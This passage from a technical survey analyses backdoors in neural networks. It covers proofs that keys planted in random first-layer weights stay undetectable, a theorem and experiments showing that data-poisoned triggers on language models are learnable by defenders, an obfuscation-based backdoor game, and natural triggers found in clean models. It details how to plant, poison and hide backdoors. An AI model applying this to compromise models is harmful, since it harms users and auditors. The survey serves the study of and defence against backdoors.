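It is unclear how far the explanation extends to photographs. The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite training time. Photographs also don't form clusters at right angles to one another, since two unrelated pictures can share a bright sky or a dark background. Gradient flow doesn't favour fragile networks in every setting, either. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that it learns robust classifiers for a mixture of Gaussian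 clusters with orthonormal centres. The theorem of Frei and colleagues is specific to ReLU networks and two loss functions, so training may reach a different solution with another activation or loss function.

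## Proofs that honest and backdoored networks can share a weakness

Anyone who can compute a gradient can exploit the fragility of untampered random networks. Claim (b) concerns a different weakness, which honest and backdoored networks both contain but no efficient algorithm can find. Whether an undetectability proof supports this claim depends on whether it proves computational or statistical indistinguishability.

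### What indistinguishability carries over

Computational undetectability implies that an efficient attack that works without the key succeeds at the same rate on backdoored and honest models, up to a negligible difference. Such an attack draws a random input $x$ and looks for a nearby $x'$ that the model labels differently. Anyone can check for success by measuring the distance between $x$ and $x'$ and running the model on both, so the attack and the check together form an efficient test for backdoors. If the attack succeeded on 40% of backdoored models but only 30% of honest ones, guessing "backdoored" after each success would give an advantage of 0.1, which undetectability rules out.

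An undetectable backdoor thus neither helps nor hinders outsiders. If following gradients fools the honest model, it fools the backdoored one about equally often. If no efficient attack works on the honest model, none works on the backdoored one without the key. (When the undetectability is only black-box, this covers only attacks that rely on queries.)

The key holder's attack does not carry over to the honest network, because a tester cannot run it without the key. The existence of an adversarial example need not carry over either, since checking for one may require searching every nearby input. This is why a tester can fail to distinguish the fragile classifier of Goldwasser and colleagues from a perfectly robust one.

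Statistical closeness is much stronger. If the distributions of honest and backdoored models are within statistical distance $\varepsilon$, then for every property $E$ of the weights, however hard it is to check,

$$\big|\Pr[\text{honest model has } E]-\Pr[\text{backdoored model has } E]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

A backdoored model always contains the weakness that its key exploits. An honest model therefore contains a weakness of the same kind with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at least 90% of honest models would have such a weakness, although nobody would know where it was.

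### Three constraints on the network

Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical closeness for networks of the form $M(x) = g(Ax)$, where $x$ has $n$ coordinates. They impose three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
- The remaining layers, which together compute $g$, neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. For some positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $\alpha\|u-v\| \le \|g(u)-g(v)\| \le \beta\|u-v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz.
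- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The backdoor key is a vector $z$ whose coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$ and for which the first layer gives $Az \approx 0$. The key holder uses it by adding it to an input $x$. Since $A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$, the rest of the network receives almost the same values as before, and its output barely changes. The inputs $x$ and $x+z$ form a colliding pair, which is the invariance-based kind of adversarial example.

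The upper limit $\beta$ keeps the later layers from magnifying the small difference that remains. The lower limit $\alpha$ makes the first layer the only possible source of collisions. Without it, an outsider might find colliding pairs more easily in a later layer, and the key would give little advantage. An ordinary ReLU violates this limit because it turns all negative numbers into zero. Bogdanov and colleagues instead use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01.

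### Random projections of whole numbers

Multiplying by a Gaussian matrix $A$ with $m$ rows is a common way to compress data. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), this projection approximately preserves lengths, up to a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. The length of $Ax$ is close to $\sqrt{m}\,\|x\|$ for any fixed vector $x$, and for all vectors in a fixed set at once if the set is not too large.

The guarantee fails if an attacker chooses the vector after seeing $A$. Because $n$ is larger than $m$, the attacker can use linear algebra to quickly find nonzero vectors with $Ax = 0$. Limiting the size of the coordinates does not prevent this, since the attacker can scale the vector down. Requiring whole numbers of any size does not prevent it either, since the attacker can scale the vector up until rounding hardly matters. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid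 Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, show that the problem changes when every coordinate must be a whole number between $-B$ and $B$.

Nearly cancelled vectors still exist under both restrictions because there are so many candidates. For example, if $A$ has a single row of 20 Gaussian numbers, putting a plus or minus sign in front of each number gives about a million possible sums, most of them between $-9$ and 9. With so many sums in a short interval, the one closest to zero is typically about 0.00001 away.

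With $m$ rows, the same signs have to work for every row. A row's signed sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$, and the probability that it is at most $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ is about $0.8\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is small. If $N$ is the number of sign vectors that meet this limit in all $m$ rows, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \approx 2^n (0.8\kappa)^m.$$

This falls to about one when $\kappa$ is of order $2^{-n/m}$. For coordinates between $-B$ and $B$, the corresponding threshold is of order $(2B+1)^{-n/m}$.

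Efficient algorithms fall far short of this threshold. One simple method from the 2025 paper goes through the columns of $A$ in order and adds or subtracts each one, whichever keeps the running total shorter. For large $m$, the total settles at a length of about $0.63m$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $m = 100$, that is 63, compared with about 316 for random signs, a reduction by a factor of five. Sign vectors exist that reduce the length by a factor of about 1,000. When a larger range of coefficients is allowed, the method multiplies the early columns by $B$ to make the coefficient vector long, then uses smaller and smaller multiples of the later columns to shorten the total. This improves the result only in proportion to $B$.

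Bogdanov and colleagues argue in that paper that no efficient algorithm does much better. As geometric evidence, they prove that certain groups of solutions, with all the angles between them in a narrow range, almost never occur. Algorithms that fix one coordinate at a time and produce vectors of predictable length would generate such groups when run on related matrices, so these algorithms must fail. The proof does not rule out other kinds of algorithm, and the evidence against those comes from lattices.

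### Why outsiders cannot find the vectors

A fast way of finding nearly cancelled vectors in random matrices would also find short vectors in every lattice. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, prove this directly. Their argument, slightly simplified, starts with an arbitrary lattice in $m$ dimensions, described by long basis vectors, and proceeds as follows:

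1. Draw $n$ random points from a Gaussian distribution so wide that each point is almost equally likely to fall anywhere within a cell of the lattice.
2. Record where in its cell each point falls, as fractions of the basis vectors. These fractions form an $m \times n$ matrix of practically uniform random numbers, which contains no trace of the original lattice.
3. Ask the supposed algorithm for signs that nearly cancel the columns of this matrix.
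4. Add up the original points with the same signs. The total differs from a lattice vector only by a small remainder. Subtracting the remainder gives a lattice vector shorter than the longest ones in the basis.

Repeating the procedure produces shorter and shorter vectors. It works on any lattice, even though the algorithm only has to work on random matrices. So if finding short vectors is hard in some lattices, then finding vectors that a typical matrix nearly cancels is also hard.

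The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues gives a second proof based on CLWE, the assumption behind the random-features backdoor. In a CLWE problem, each column $a_j$ of $A$ comes with a number. Either every number is $\langle s, a_j\rangle$ plus a small error, modulo 1, for a secret vector $s$, or every number is purely random. Suppose an attacker has a whole-number vector $x$ with $Ax \approx 0$. The attacker can multiply each number by the matching coordinate of $x$ and add the results. In the first case, this gives $\langle s, Ax\rangle$ plus a small error, which is close to a whole number. In the second case, the sum can be anything. The attacker can therefore use $x$ to tell the two cases apart, which solves CLWE. For the network backdoor, the paper's stated assumption is Learning With Errors, the older version of the problem, in which the numbers are integers modulo some $q$.

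Both proofs require many more columns than rows. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's result requires $n$ to grow like $m$ raised to a power greater than one, and they leave open whether the problem remains hard when $n$ is only a constant multiple of $m$.

### Planting a vector in a Gaussian matrix

Since nobody can efficiently find $z$ for a given $A$, the trainer chooses $z$ first. The sampling procedure of Bogdanov and colleagues draws random signs for $z$ and then generates each row of $A$ so that it nearly cancels $z$. For each row, it draws a target $b$ from a Gaussian distribution restricted to values between $-\kappa\sqrt{n}$ and $\kappa\sqrt{n}$. It then draws the row from the Gaussian distribution restricted to vectors $a$ with $\langle a, z\rangle = b$. An equivalent method is to draw an ordinary Gaussian row $g$ and correct it:

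$$a = g - \frac{\langle g, z\rangle - b}{n}\, z.$$

With $n = 4$, $g = (0.9, -0.3, 1.2, 0.4)$, $z = (1, -1, 1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the inner product $\langle g, z\rangle$ is 2.8, so the correction moves each coordinate by 0.7 and gives $a = (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, -0.3)$. The signed sum is then $0.2 - 0.4 + 0.5 - 0.3 = 0$. The correction is less noticeable in longer rows, because its typical size is $1/\sqrt{n}$ per coordinate. For $n = 784$, that is about 0.04, while the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.

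The resulting matrix does not have exactly the honest distribution. Suppose one matrix nearly cancels 10 sign vectors and another nearly cancels 20. The trainer can reach the second matrix from twice as many choices of $z$, so the procedure doubles its probability density relative to the first. In general, the density of a backdoored matrix $A$ is the honest density multiplied by $N(A)$, the number of sign vectors that $A$ nearly cancels, and rescaled so that the total probability is 1. If $N$ were the same for every matrix, the two distributions would be identical.

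The distance between them therefore depends on how much $N$ varies:

$$\text{statistical distance} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}},$$

where the averages are over honest matrices. If $N$ has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, the ratio is 1.01 and the distance is at most about 0.07.

To bound the ratio, Bogdanov and colleagues write $\mathbb{E}[N^2]$ as a sum over pairs of sign vectors, where each term is the probability that $A$ nearly cancels both. If these events were independent for every pair, the ratio would be exactly 1. They are not quite independent, because a projection sends similar vectors to similar outputs. Let $\rho$ be the share of coordinates on which two sign vectors agree minus the share on which they disagree. The joint probability is then at most

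$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho^2)^{m/2}}$$

times what it would be under independence. For two random sign vectors, $\rho^2$ is about $1/n$, and the factor is about $1 + m/(2n)$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, this is 1.005.

Pairs that agree on almost every coordinate have a much larger factor, but they are such a tiny share of all pairs that they contribute little if $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is large. Most of the variation in $N$ comes from the vast number of pairs that are nearly at right angles. The condition on $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is essential because every sign vector also forms a pair with itself, which makes the ratio at least $1/\mathbb{E}[N]$. If honest matrices are expected to have far fewer than one nearly cancelled vector, the bound becomes useless.

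When $\kappa$ is a suitable constant times $2^{-n/m}$, the distance is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, provided that $m$ grows with $n$ but more slowly. This bound is close to the best possible, because a simple test achieves an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The test adds up the squares of all the matrix entries. In an honest matrix the total is $mn$ on average, but making the matrix nearly cancel $z$ removes one direction from each row and lowers the average to about $m(n-1)$. For a $256 \times 784$ matrix, the average falls by 256 from about 200,000, while the total has a standard deviation of about 634. With the best cutoff, the test has an advantage of about 0.16.

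### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much the key helps by the backdoor's strength, $\delta_1/\delta_0$. The outputs for $x$ and $x+z$ always differ by at most $\delta_0$. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find two inputs whose outputs differ by at most $\delta_1$, except with negligible probability. A strength of 1,000 means that the key holder's collisions are at least 1,000 times closer than any that an outsider can find.

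Their main result, Theorem 7, applies to deep networks that satisfy the three constraints. The trainer can replace the honest training algorithm with one that changes only the random numbers in the first layer, so that

$$\text{statistical distance} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The symbols $\lesssim$ and $\gtrsim$ omit constants and slowly growing factors. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about $10^{27}$ times $\alpha/\beta$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ can be very small in a deep network. Each leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 can reduce it by a factor of 100, so five of them could reduce the guaranteed strength to $10^{17}$.

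If the first layers of the honest and backdoored networks are statistically close, so are the whole networks. Training may make the later layers depend on $A$ in any way, but the trainer runs the same algorithm in both cases, and applying the same algorithm to two distributions cannot increase the statistical distance between them.

To prove the claim about outsiders, suppose an efficient algorithm finds inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ whose outputs differ by at most $\delta_1$. The later layers multiply distances by at least $\alpha$, so the first-layer outputs differ by at most $\delta_1/\alpha$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is then a whole-number vector that $A$ maps close to zero, which contradicts the lattice assumption that no efficient algorithm can find such a vector.

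There is a gap in this argument, because the lattice assumption concerns honest matrices and the algorithm receives a backdoored one. Statistical distance alone doesn't close the gap. If the distance is 0.1, an attack could succeed on 5% of backdoored matrices and never on honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use the ratio from the counting argument directly. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on backdoored matrices, it succeeds on honest ones with probability at least

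$$p^2\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}.$$

When the ratio is close to 1, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time on backdoored matrices must succeed at least about 0.25% of the time on honest ones. That rate is not negligible, so the attack would break the lattice assumption.

### A weakness that was there already

Theorem 7 also has a consequence for untampered networks. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that every model satisfying their constraints contains colliding pairs that no efficient algorithm can find, though more precisely this holds for almost every such model. A backdoored first layer always has a nearly cancelled sign vector, so by the last formula with $p = 1$, an honest one has such a vector with probability at least $\mathbb{E}[N]^2/\mathbb{E}[N^2]$. In the example with $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, this bound is about 99.5%.

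An honest network usually has many such vectors. If $\kappa$ is twice $2^{-n/m}$ in the same example, the expected number is about $1.6^{100}$, or roughly $10^{20}$. The trainer who plants a backdoor knows one of them, and nobody knows the rest.

Claim (b) requires this, and the random-features backdoor does not provide it. In the new construction, the trainer hardly changes the network but knows one of its weaknesses. Checking that the first layer came from a public source of randomness would prevent the trainer from knowing a colliding pair, but such pairs would still exist.

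Because only the trainer can know $z$, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a harmless use for it as proof of who trained a model. A verifier would run the model on the all-zero input and on $z$, then check that the outputs are unusually close. But this reveals $z$ to the verifier, and the same vector works for every input. The trainer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the trainer knows such a vector without revealing it.

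### What kind of weakness it is

The shared weakness differs from the one that makes ordinary classifiers fragile. The two inputs in a colliding pair produce almost the same output, and outsiders cannot find such pairs by following gradients or by any other efficient method. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a slightly altered photograph gets the wrong label.

It is also unclear how much harm the colliding pairs can do, because the definition only requires the two inputs to be distinct. In an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, adding $z$ changes each pixel by one level. People would not notice this, and a model should give nearly the same output for two images that look identical. The key holder can make the change visible by adding a multiple of $z$, such as $50z$, which the first layer also nearly cancels. But $z$ is a random pattern of signs, so the altered image looks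 like the original covered in static, which an image model should usually ignore. The key would be more dangerous if its holder could use it to turn a picture of one object into a picture of another while keeping the output almost the same, but the construction does not allow that.

The constraints also exclude most networks in use. Few networks keep their first layer at its random starting values. Once training changes that layer, its distribution is unknown and the counting argument no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result extends to other compressing matrices but have not proved it. The second constraint rules out any later layer that reduces the number of dimensions. A typical ten-class classifier needs such a layer because it outputs only ten numbers, so their demonstration uses an embedding model, which turns each image into a long list of numbers that another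 program can compare or classify.

### The theorem at realistic sizes

The demonstration uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each with 784 pixels. The frozen first layer reduces each picture to an embedding of 256 numbers. A linear classifier applied to the embedding correctly labels about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network can still learn something useful under the constraints. Accuracy falls to 86.5% when the researchers compress the brightness range to leave room for a multiple of the key. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its backdoored version are much closer together than those of two different boots.

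At this size, the theorem guarantees very little. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the statistical distance is $\sqrt{256/784} \approx 0.57$, which would guarantee the weakness in only 43% of honest networks. The true distance may be smaller, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate to future work. Dividing $2^{n/m} \approx 8$ by $\sqrt{nm} = 448$ gives a guaranteed strength of about 0.02, even before the loss from later layers, while a backdoor needs a strength above 1 to be useful.

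A direct comparison is slightly more favorable to the key. At $\kappa = 1/8$, the key reduces the effect of static on the first layer to about an eighth of its usual size. The column-by-column method, which works without the key, reduces it to $0.63\sqrt{m/n}$, or about 0.36, of its usual size. The effect that remains is therefore roughly three times smaller with the key.

The trainer can get much closer collisions by choosing a smaller $\kappa$, but then honest networks no longer share the weakness. At $\kappa = 0.001$, the formula for $\mathbb{E}[N]$ gives an expected number of nearly cancelled sign vectors of about $10^{-557}$ in an honest $256 \times 784$ matrix. A tester with unlimited time could search for such a vector and identify the backdoored matrix almost without error, so the statistical distance would be close to 1.

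The experiments with the most impressive strengths have the same problem. Bogdanov and colleagues planted a key in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, then used three simple methods to look for other vectors with coordinates $-1$, 0 or 1 that the matrix maps close to zero. The first picks the shortest column, the second is the column-by-column method, and the third rounds a real vector with $Ax = 0$. The table compares the length of $Az$ for the planted key with the best result of the three methods. Its last two columns use the counting argument to estimate how many vectors would do at least as well as the key in expectation if the matrix were honest.

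| Rows | Planted key | Best outside method | Expected number, coordinates $-1$ to 1 | Expected number, coordinates $-255$ to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.03 | $10^{-63}$ | $10^{138}$ |
| 20 | $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.09 | $10^{-172}$ | $10^{6}$ |
| 30 | $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.13 | $10^{-280}$ | $10^{-125}$ |

The key outperforms the best method that doesn't use it by a factor of 200 to 400 million, and Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly $10^9$. But an honest matrix would almost surely have no vector of comparable quality with coordinates between $-1$ and 1. So in these experiments, as in the random-features backdoor, the trainer created the weakness rather than merely learning of an existing one.

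If the search allows the difference between two images to have any coordinate from $-255$ to 255, an honest matrix with 10 rows has an enormous number of collisions as close as the planted one. There are about $10^{241}$ possible images of 100 pixels, while a grid fine enough to separate outputs at the planted distance has fewer than $10^{150}$ cells, so many images must share a cell. These collisions are less useful than the key. A typical one changes pixels by more than 100 levels, so adding the same vector to most other images would push some pixels out of range. With 30 rows, even this wider search would almost surely find nothing.

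The experiments also leave some doubt about how well the key is hidden. None of the three methods in the table is a lattice attack, but the researchers separately tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on matrices with up to 50 columns. When the number of columns was 10/3 times the number of rows, LLL found the key only when $\kappa$ was below about $10^{-m/3}$. They expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices, but an attacker can reduce such errors by calculating with more digits. A strength of $10^9$ is therefore the key holder's advantage over three simple methods, and a better lattice attack might find the key itself. The lattice proofs do not rule this out, because a matrix with three to ten times as many columns as rows is far from the regime they cover.

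Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that statistical closeness fails when $\kappa$ is very small. They consider it plausible that the two kinds of network would still be computationally indistinguishable, and report that a standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the rows of a planted matrix. If they are right, very strong backdoors of this kind could go undetected in every practical audit, which would support claim (c). But computational indistinguishability does not imply that honest networks have the weakness too, so these backdoors would not support claim (b).

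## Triggers learned from data: theorems and experiments

In every backdoor described so far, the trainer puts the secret into the network directly, either by adding a signature check or by tampering with the random weights. Many attackers, however, can only slip examples into data that somebody else will use for training, which is called data poisoning. In a standard version, the attacker pastes a small red square onto about 1% of the training images and labels those images "dog". The trained network then tends to label any picture with a red square as a dog.

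Honest training also shapes a network through its data, so if data alone cannot introduce some kinds of weakness, that narrows the possible sources of natural vulnerability.

### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) asks whether poisoning can plant a backdoor that is as secure as cryptography. It describes a backdoor by its trigger rule $V$, a function that returns 1 for inputs that should set off the backdoor and 0 for all others. The rule can be as simple as "contains the word *zebra*", or it could depend on a secret key, like the pseudorandom function $F_k$ in the hardness proofs. In that case, a defender who had collected thousands of old triggers still could not tell whether a new input was one.

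The attacker draws inputs from a distribution $D$, labels each input $x$ with $V(x)$, and trains a model on the resulting set $S$ to respond maliciously to inputs labelled 1 and normally to the rest. Installation succeeds if, on fresh inputs from $D$, the backdoor fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. The theorem is that no rule can be both installable this way and hard to learn from examples.

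The proof is short. Let $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ be the poisoned model, and let $B(M,x)$ equal 1 if model $M$ gives the malicious response to $x$. Define

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x).$$

To compute $h_S$, one trains on the labelled examples, feeds $x$ to the resulting model and checks whether the backdoor fires. This takes polynomial time and uses $V$ only through the labels in $S$, so the training procedure is itself an efficient learner for $V$. The function $h_S$ is wrong only where the installed backdoor misfires, which gives

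$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[h_S(x)\neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

Suppose first that no efficient algorithm can learn $V$. Then no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because such a procedure would itself learn $V$. A model trained on triggers that follow $F_k$ could memorise those triggers, but it would do no better than chance on new ones.

If poisoning can install $V$, a defender who has as many labelled examples from $D$ as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule just as accurately, without examining the delivered model's weights.

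Making the rule depend on a secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the model's input, for example in hidden instructions that accompany every request, a defender who sees the full input also sees the key. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the proof still applies.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the rule to affect the model only through the labels. The architecture, starting weights and training randomness must not depend on $V$. The attacker may choose $D$ to suit the rule, but the backdoor must work on that distribution. Kaneko excludes direct edits to the weights, tampered randomness, training inputs optimised against a secret key, and models that consult an outside service. Both constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues use an excluded channel, so the theorem does not contradict them.

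The defender also needs representative labelled triggers, which can be hard to obtain. Suppose the rule is "contains one particular string of 20 random letters". One recorded attack reveals the string, but a defender who has never seen a trigger has no examples to learn from, and there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings. The theorem does not establish how hard it is to find a first trigger, to detect that a model has a backdoor, or to remove one. Kaneko expects defenders to get triggers by investigating past attacks or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

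A defender who has recovered the rule may still be unable to produce new triggers. In some digital signature schemes, anyone can compute the public key from a few signed messages, so a training procedure designed for the purpose could install a signature check from examples alone. Defenders could recover that check and block every trigger, but they could not make new triggers without the secret key. Nothing suggests that gradient descent on an ordinary network would discover such a check, but the theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns recognising triggers, not producing them.

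### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further) to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. The defender receives the same number of labelled examples and fine-tunes the same base model to detect triggers.

In the first experiment, the inputs are sequences of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1023, and the rule uses a secret list of weights $w$:

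$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad (w \cdot x \bmod 1024) \ge 512.$$

In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule depends only on whether the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random, and recovering them is an instance of Learning With Rounding, a relative of Learning With Errors.

A smaller example shows why the hard rule gives a learner little useful information. With weights $(3, 5)$ and modulus 8, an input is a trigger if its weighted sum leaves a remainder of 4 or more. The input $(2, 7)$ gives $6 + 35 = 41$, which leaves 1, so it is not a trigger. Changing the 2 to a 3 gives 44, which leaves 4, so $(3, 7)$ is a trigger. With 16 large random weights, a change of 1 in any number can flip the answer, and no single number in the sequence helps to predict it.

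The table gives the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. The scores average the accuracy on triggers and on non-triggers, so 0.50 is chance.

| Model | One secret position: attacker | One secret position: defender | Sixteen secret weights: attacker | Sixteen secret weights: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
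| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Both keys are secret, but the attacker can install only the rule that the defender can learn. With the easy rule, the attacker's and defender's scores both rise with the number of triggers. For Qwen, as the number of triggers grows from 10 to 1,000, the attacker's score rises from 0.51 to 0.79 and the defender's from 0.48 to 0.76.

With the hard rule, the attacker's models score 0.82 to 0.87 on the examples they trained on, so they memorise many of the labels without finding the rule. On fresh examples, Llama, for instance, gives the hostile response to 30% of triggers and 30% of non-triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so this half of the experiment shows only that gradient-based training fails to find the rule, and a different algorithm might still find it.

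The second experiment uses ordinary text, and the backdoor should fire only if all of $k$ chosen strings appear, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. For every $k$, the attacker's typical number was equal to the defender's or one step lower.

Two sides with the same base model and the same kind of labels do about equally well, as one would expect. In a harder test, the defender had no labels. An existing tool, Piccolo, searched the backdoored model for candidate triggers, and the defender labelled inputs by checking whether the model gave the hostile response. This approach needed no extra examples for one or two strings and about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs did not reach the target even with 10,000 examples. For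 complicated rules, then, the attacker's remaining protection is the difficulty of collecting triggers.

Kaneko also reproduced three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choice. The attacker scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make the rules harder to learn.

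### Attackers who choose the function directly

An attacker with full control of the model does not have to teach it anything. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study such an attacker in a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ and an honest function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws one input $x^*$ from $D$ to serve as the trigger.
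3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives $x^*$ the opposite label but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender judges a particular input when it arrives, which is easier than auditing a model without knowing where to look. The trigger can be any input, not just one close to another input. Christiano and colleagues compare the attack to an adversarial example in which the attacker looks for a similar model that gives a fixed input a different label, rather than a similar input that gets a different label from a fixed model. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would make $f$ and $f^*$ interchangeable, and no defence could work.

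If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, a measure of richness that also governs how much data robust learning needs. The defender's lowest achievable chance of error is of order $d\varepsilon$, capped at the 50% that guessing gives.

The defender relearns the function from about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labelled with the function received, and predicts the label of the suspicious input $x^*$. Because $f^*$ differs from $f$ so rarely, the sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered label, so the prediction is usually the original label. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the result differs from the received function's label for $x^*$. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender errs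 in at most about 0.15% of games.

The defence fails once $\varepsilon$ reaches about $1/d$. The attacker can then concentrate $D$ on $d$ points that the class can label in every possible way. Changing one label produces another member of the class, and the other labels give no information about the original label.

The general method takes exponential time, but if the class has an efficient learner, the defender can use it for the predictions. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. The defender in Kaneko's theorem also succeeds by relearning.

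Defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. A leaf at depth 20 fixes 20 bits, so a random input reaches it with probability $2^{-20}$. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of ending at depth 20 or more.

Suppose an attacker may change the tree's output on only one input in $10^{15}$ (about $2^{-50}$). The old leaf and the new leaf for the trigger must together fix about 50 bits, or the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. The old leaf almost certainly has a depth below 20, so the new one has a depth of at least 30. A random input reaches a leaf that deep at most about once in a million times, so the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random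 examples alone.

For general programs, cryptography can make the trigger unrecognisable. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides all differences between programs of the same size and behaviour. The honest function is an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function with key $K$. To plant a trigger at $x^*$, the attacker "punctures" the key, producing a key that works everywhere except at $x^*$. The true value at $x^*$ looks like a random bit even to someone who has the punctured key. The attacker then adds a special case that makes the program output the opposite of the true value at $x^*$, and obfuscates the result.

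The proof that no efficient defender can win uses a third program, which has the punctured key but stores the correct value at $x^*$. This program behaves identically to the honest one, so the defender cannot tell the two apart once they are obfuscated. It differs from the backdoored program only in one stored bit, and the defender cannot tell whether that bit is correct, because the true value looks random. The defender therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored program and its trigger from the honest program and a random input.

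This attack requires an attacker who can write a chosen program into the model. An attacker limited to labels can't do that, so Kaneko's theorem and the obfuscation result are compatible. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but that trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still find them hard to reverse-engineer.

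They also point out that relearning may not remove bad behaviour from untampered models. In the game, an attacker adds a random trigger afterwards, so a freshly learned function is unlikely to share it. But when bad behaviour comes from training itself, learning again from similar data may reproduce it.

### Triggers in clean models

Clean networks have triggers, and networks trained on the same data often share them. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models not known to have been poisoned: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models for analysing code. They searched these models for the types of trigger used in 20 published backdoor attacks. For image models, the search used 100 to 300 pictures for most trigger types and up to 5,000 for two types whose triggers vary from picture to picture. An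 optimiser adjusted each trigger until it shifted the model's predictions towards a chosen label, and the trigger counted only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

Every model had at least one such trigger, with 315 found in total. Existing tools for detecting planted backdoors found at most 65, all of them small patches. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, caused the classifier to assign the target label to 94% of the 50,000 validation images. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

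Success rates depend heavily on the type of trigger. Across 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, patches succeeded on 88% of images on average, and changes of visual style on 90%. Slight geometric warping works well as a planted trigger but reached only 32%, and the researchers conclude that clean models have no natural version of it. The highest figure, 99.95%, means little because it comes from replacing half of each picture with part of a picture from another class, which could reasonably change a classifier's answer.

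To find the cause, Tao and colleagues optimised triggers on three networks with different architectures and tried them on five others trained on the same data. Most still succeeded on more than 70% of images, compared with 10% for guessing. One type dropped to about half on three of the networks. They conclude that the composition of the dataset is the main cause and that architecture and training method matter less. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not show which patterns in the data are responsible.

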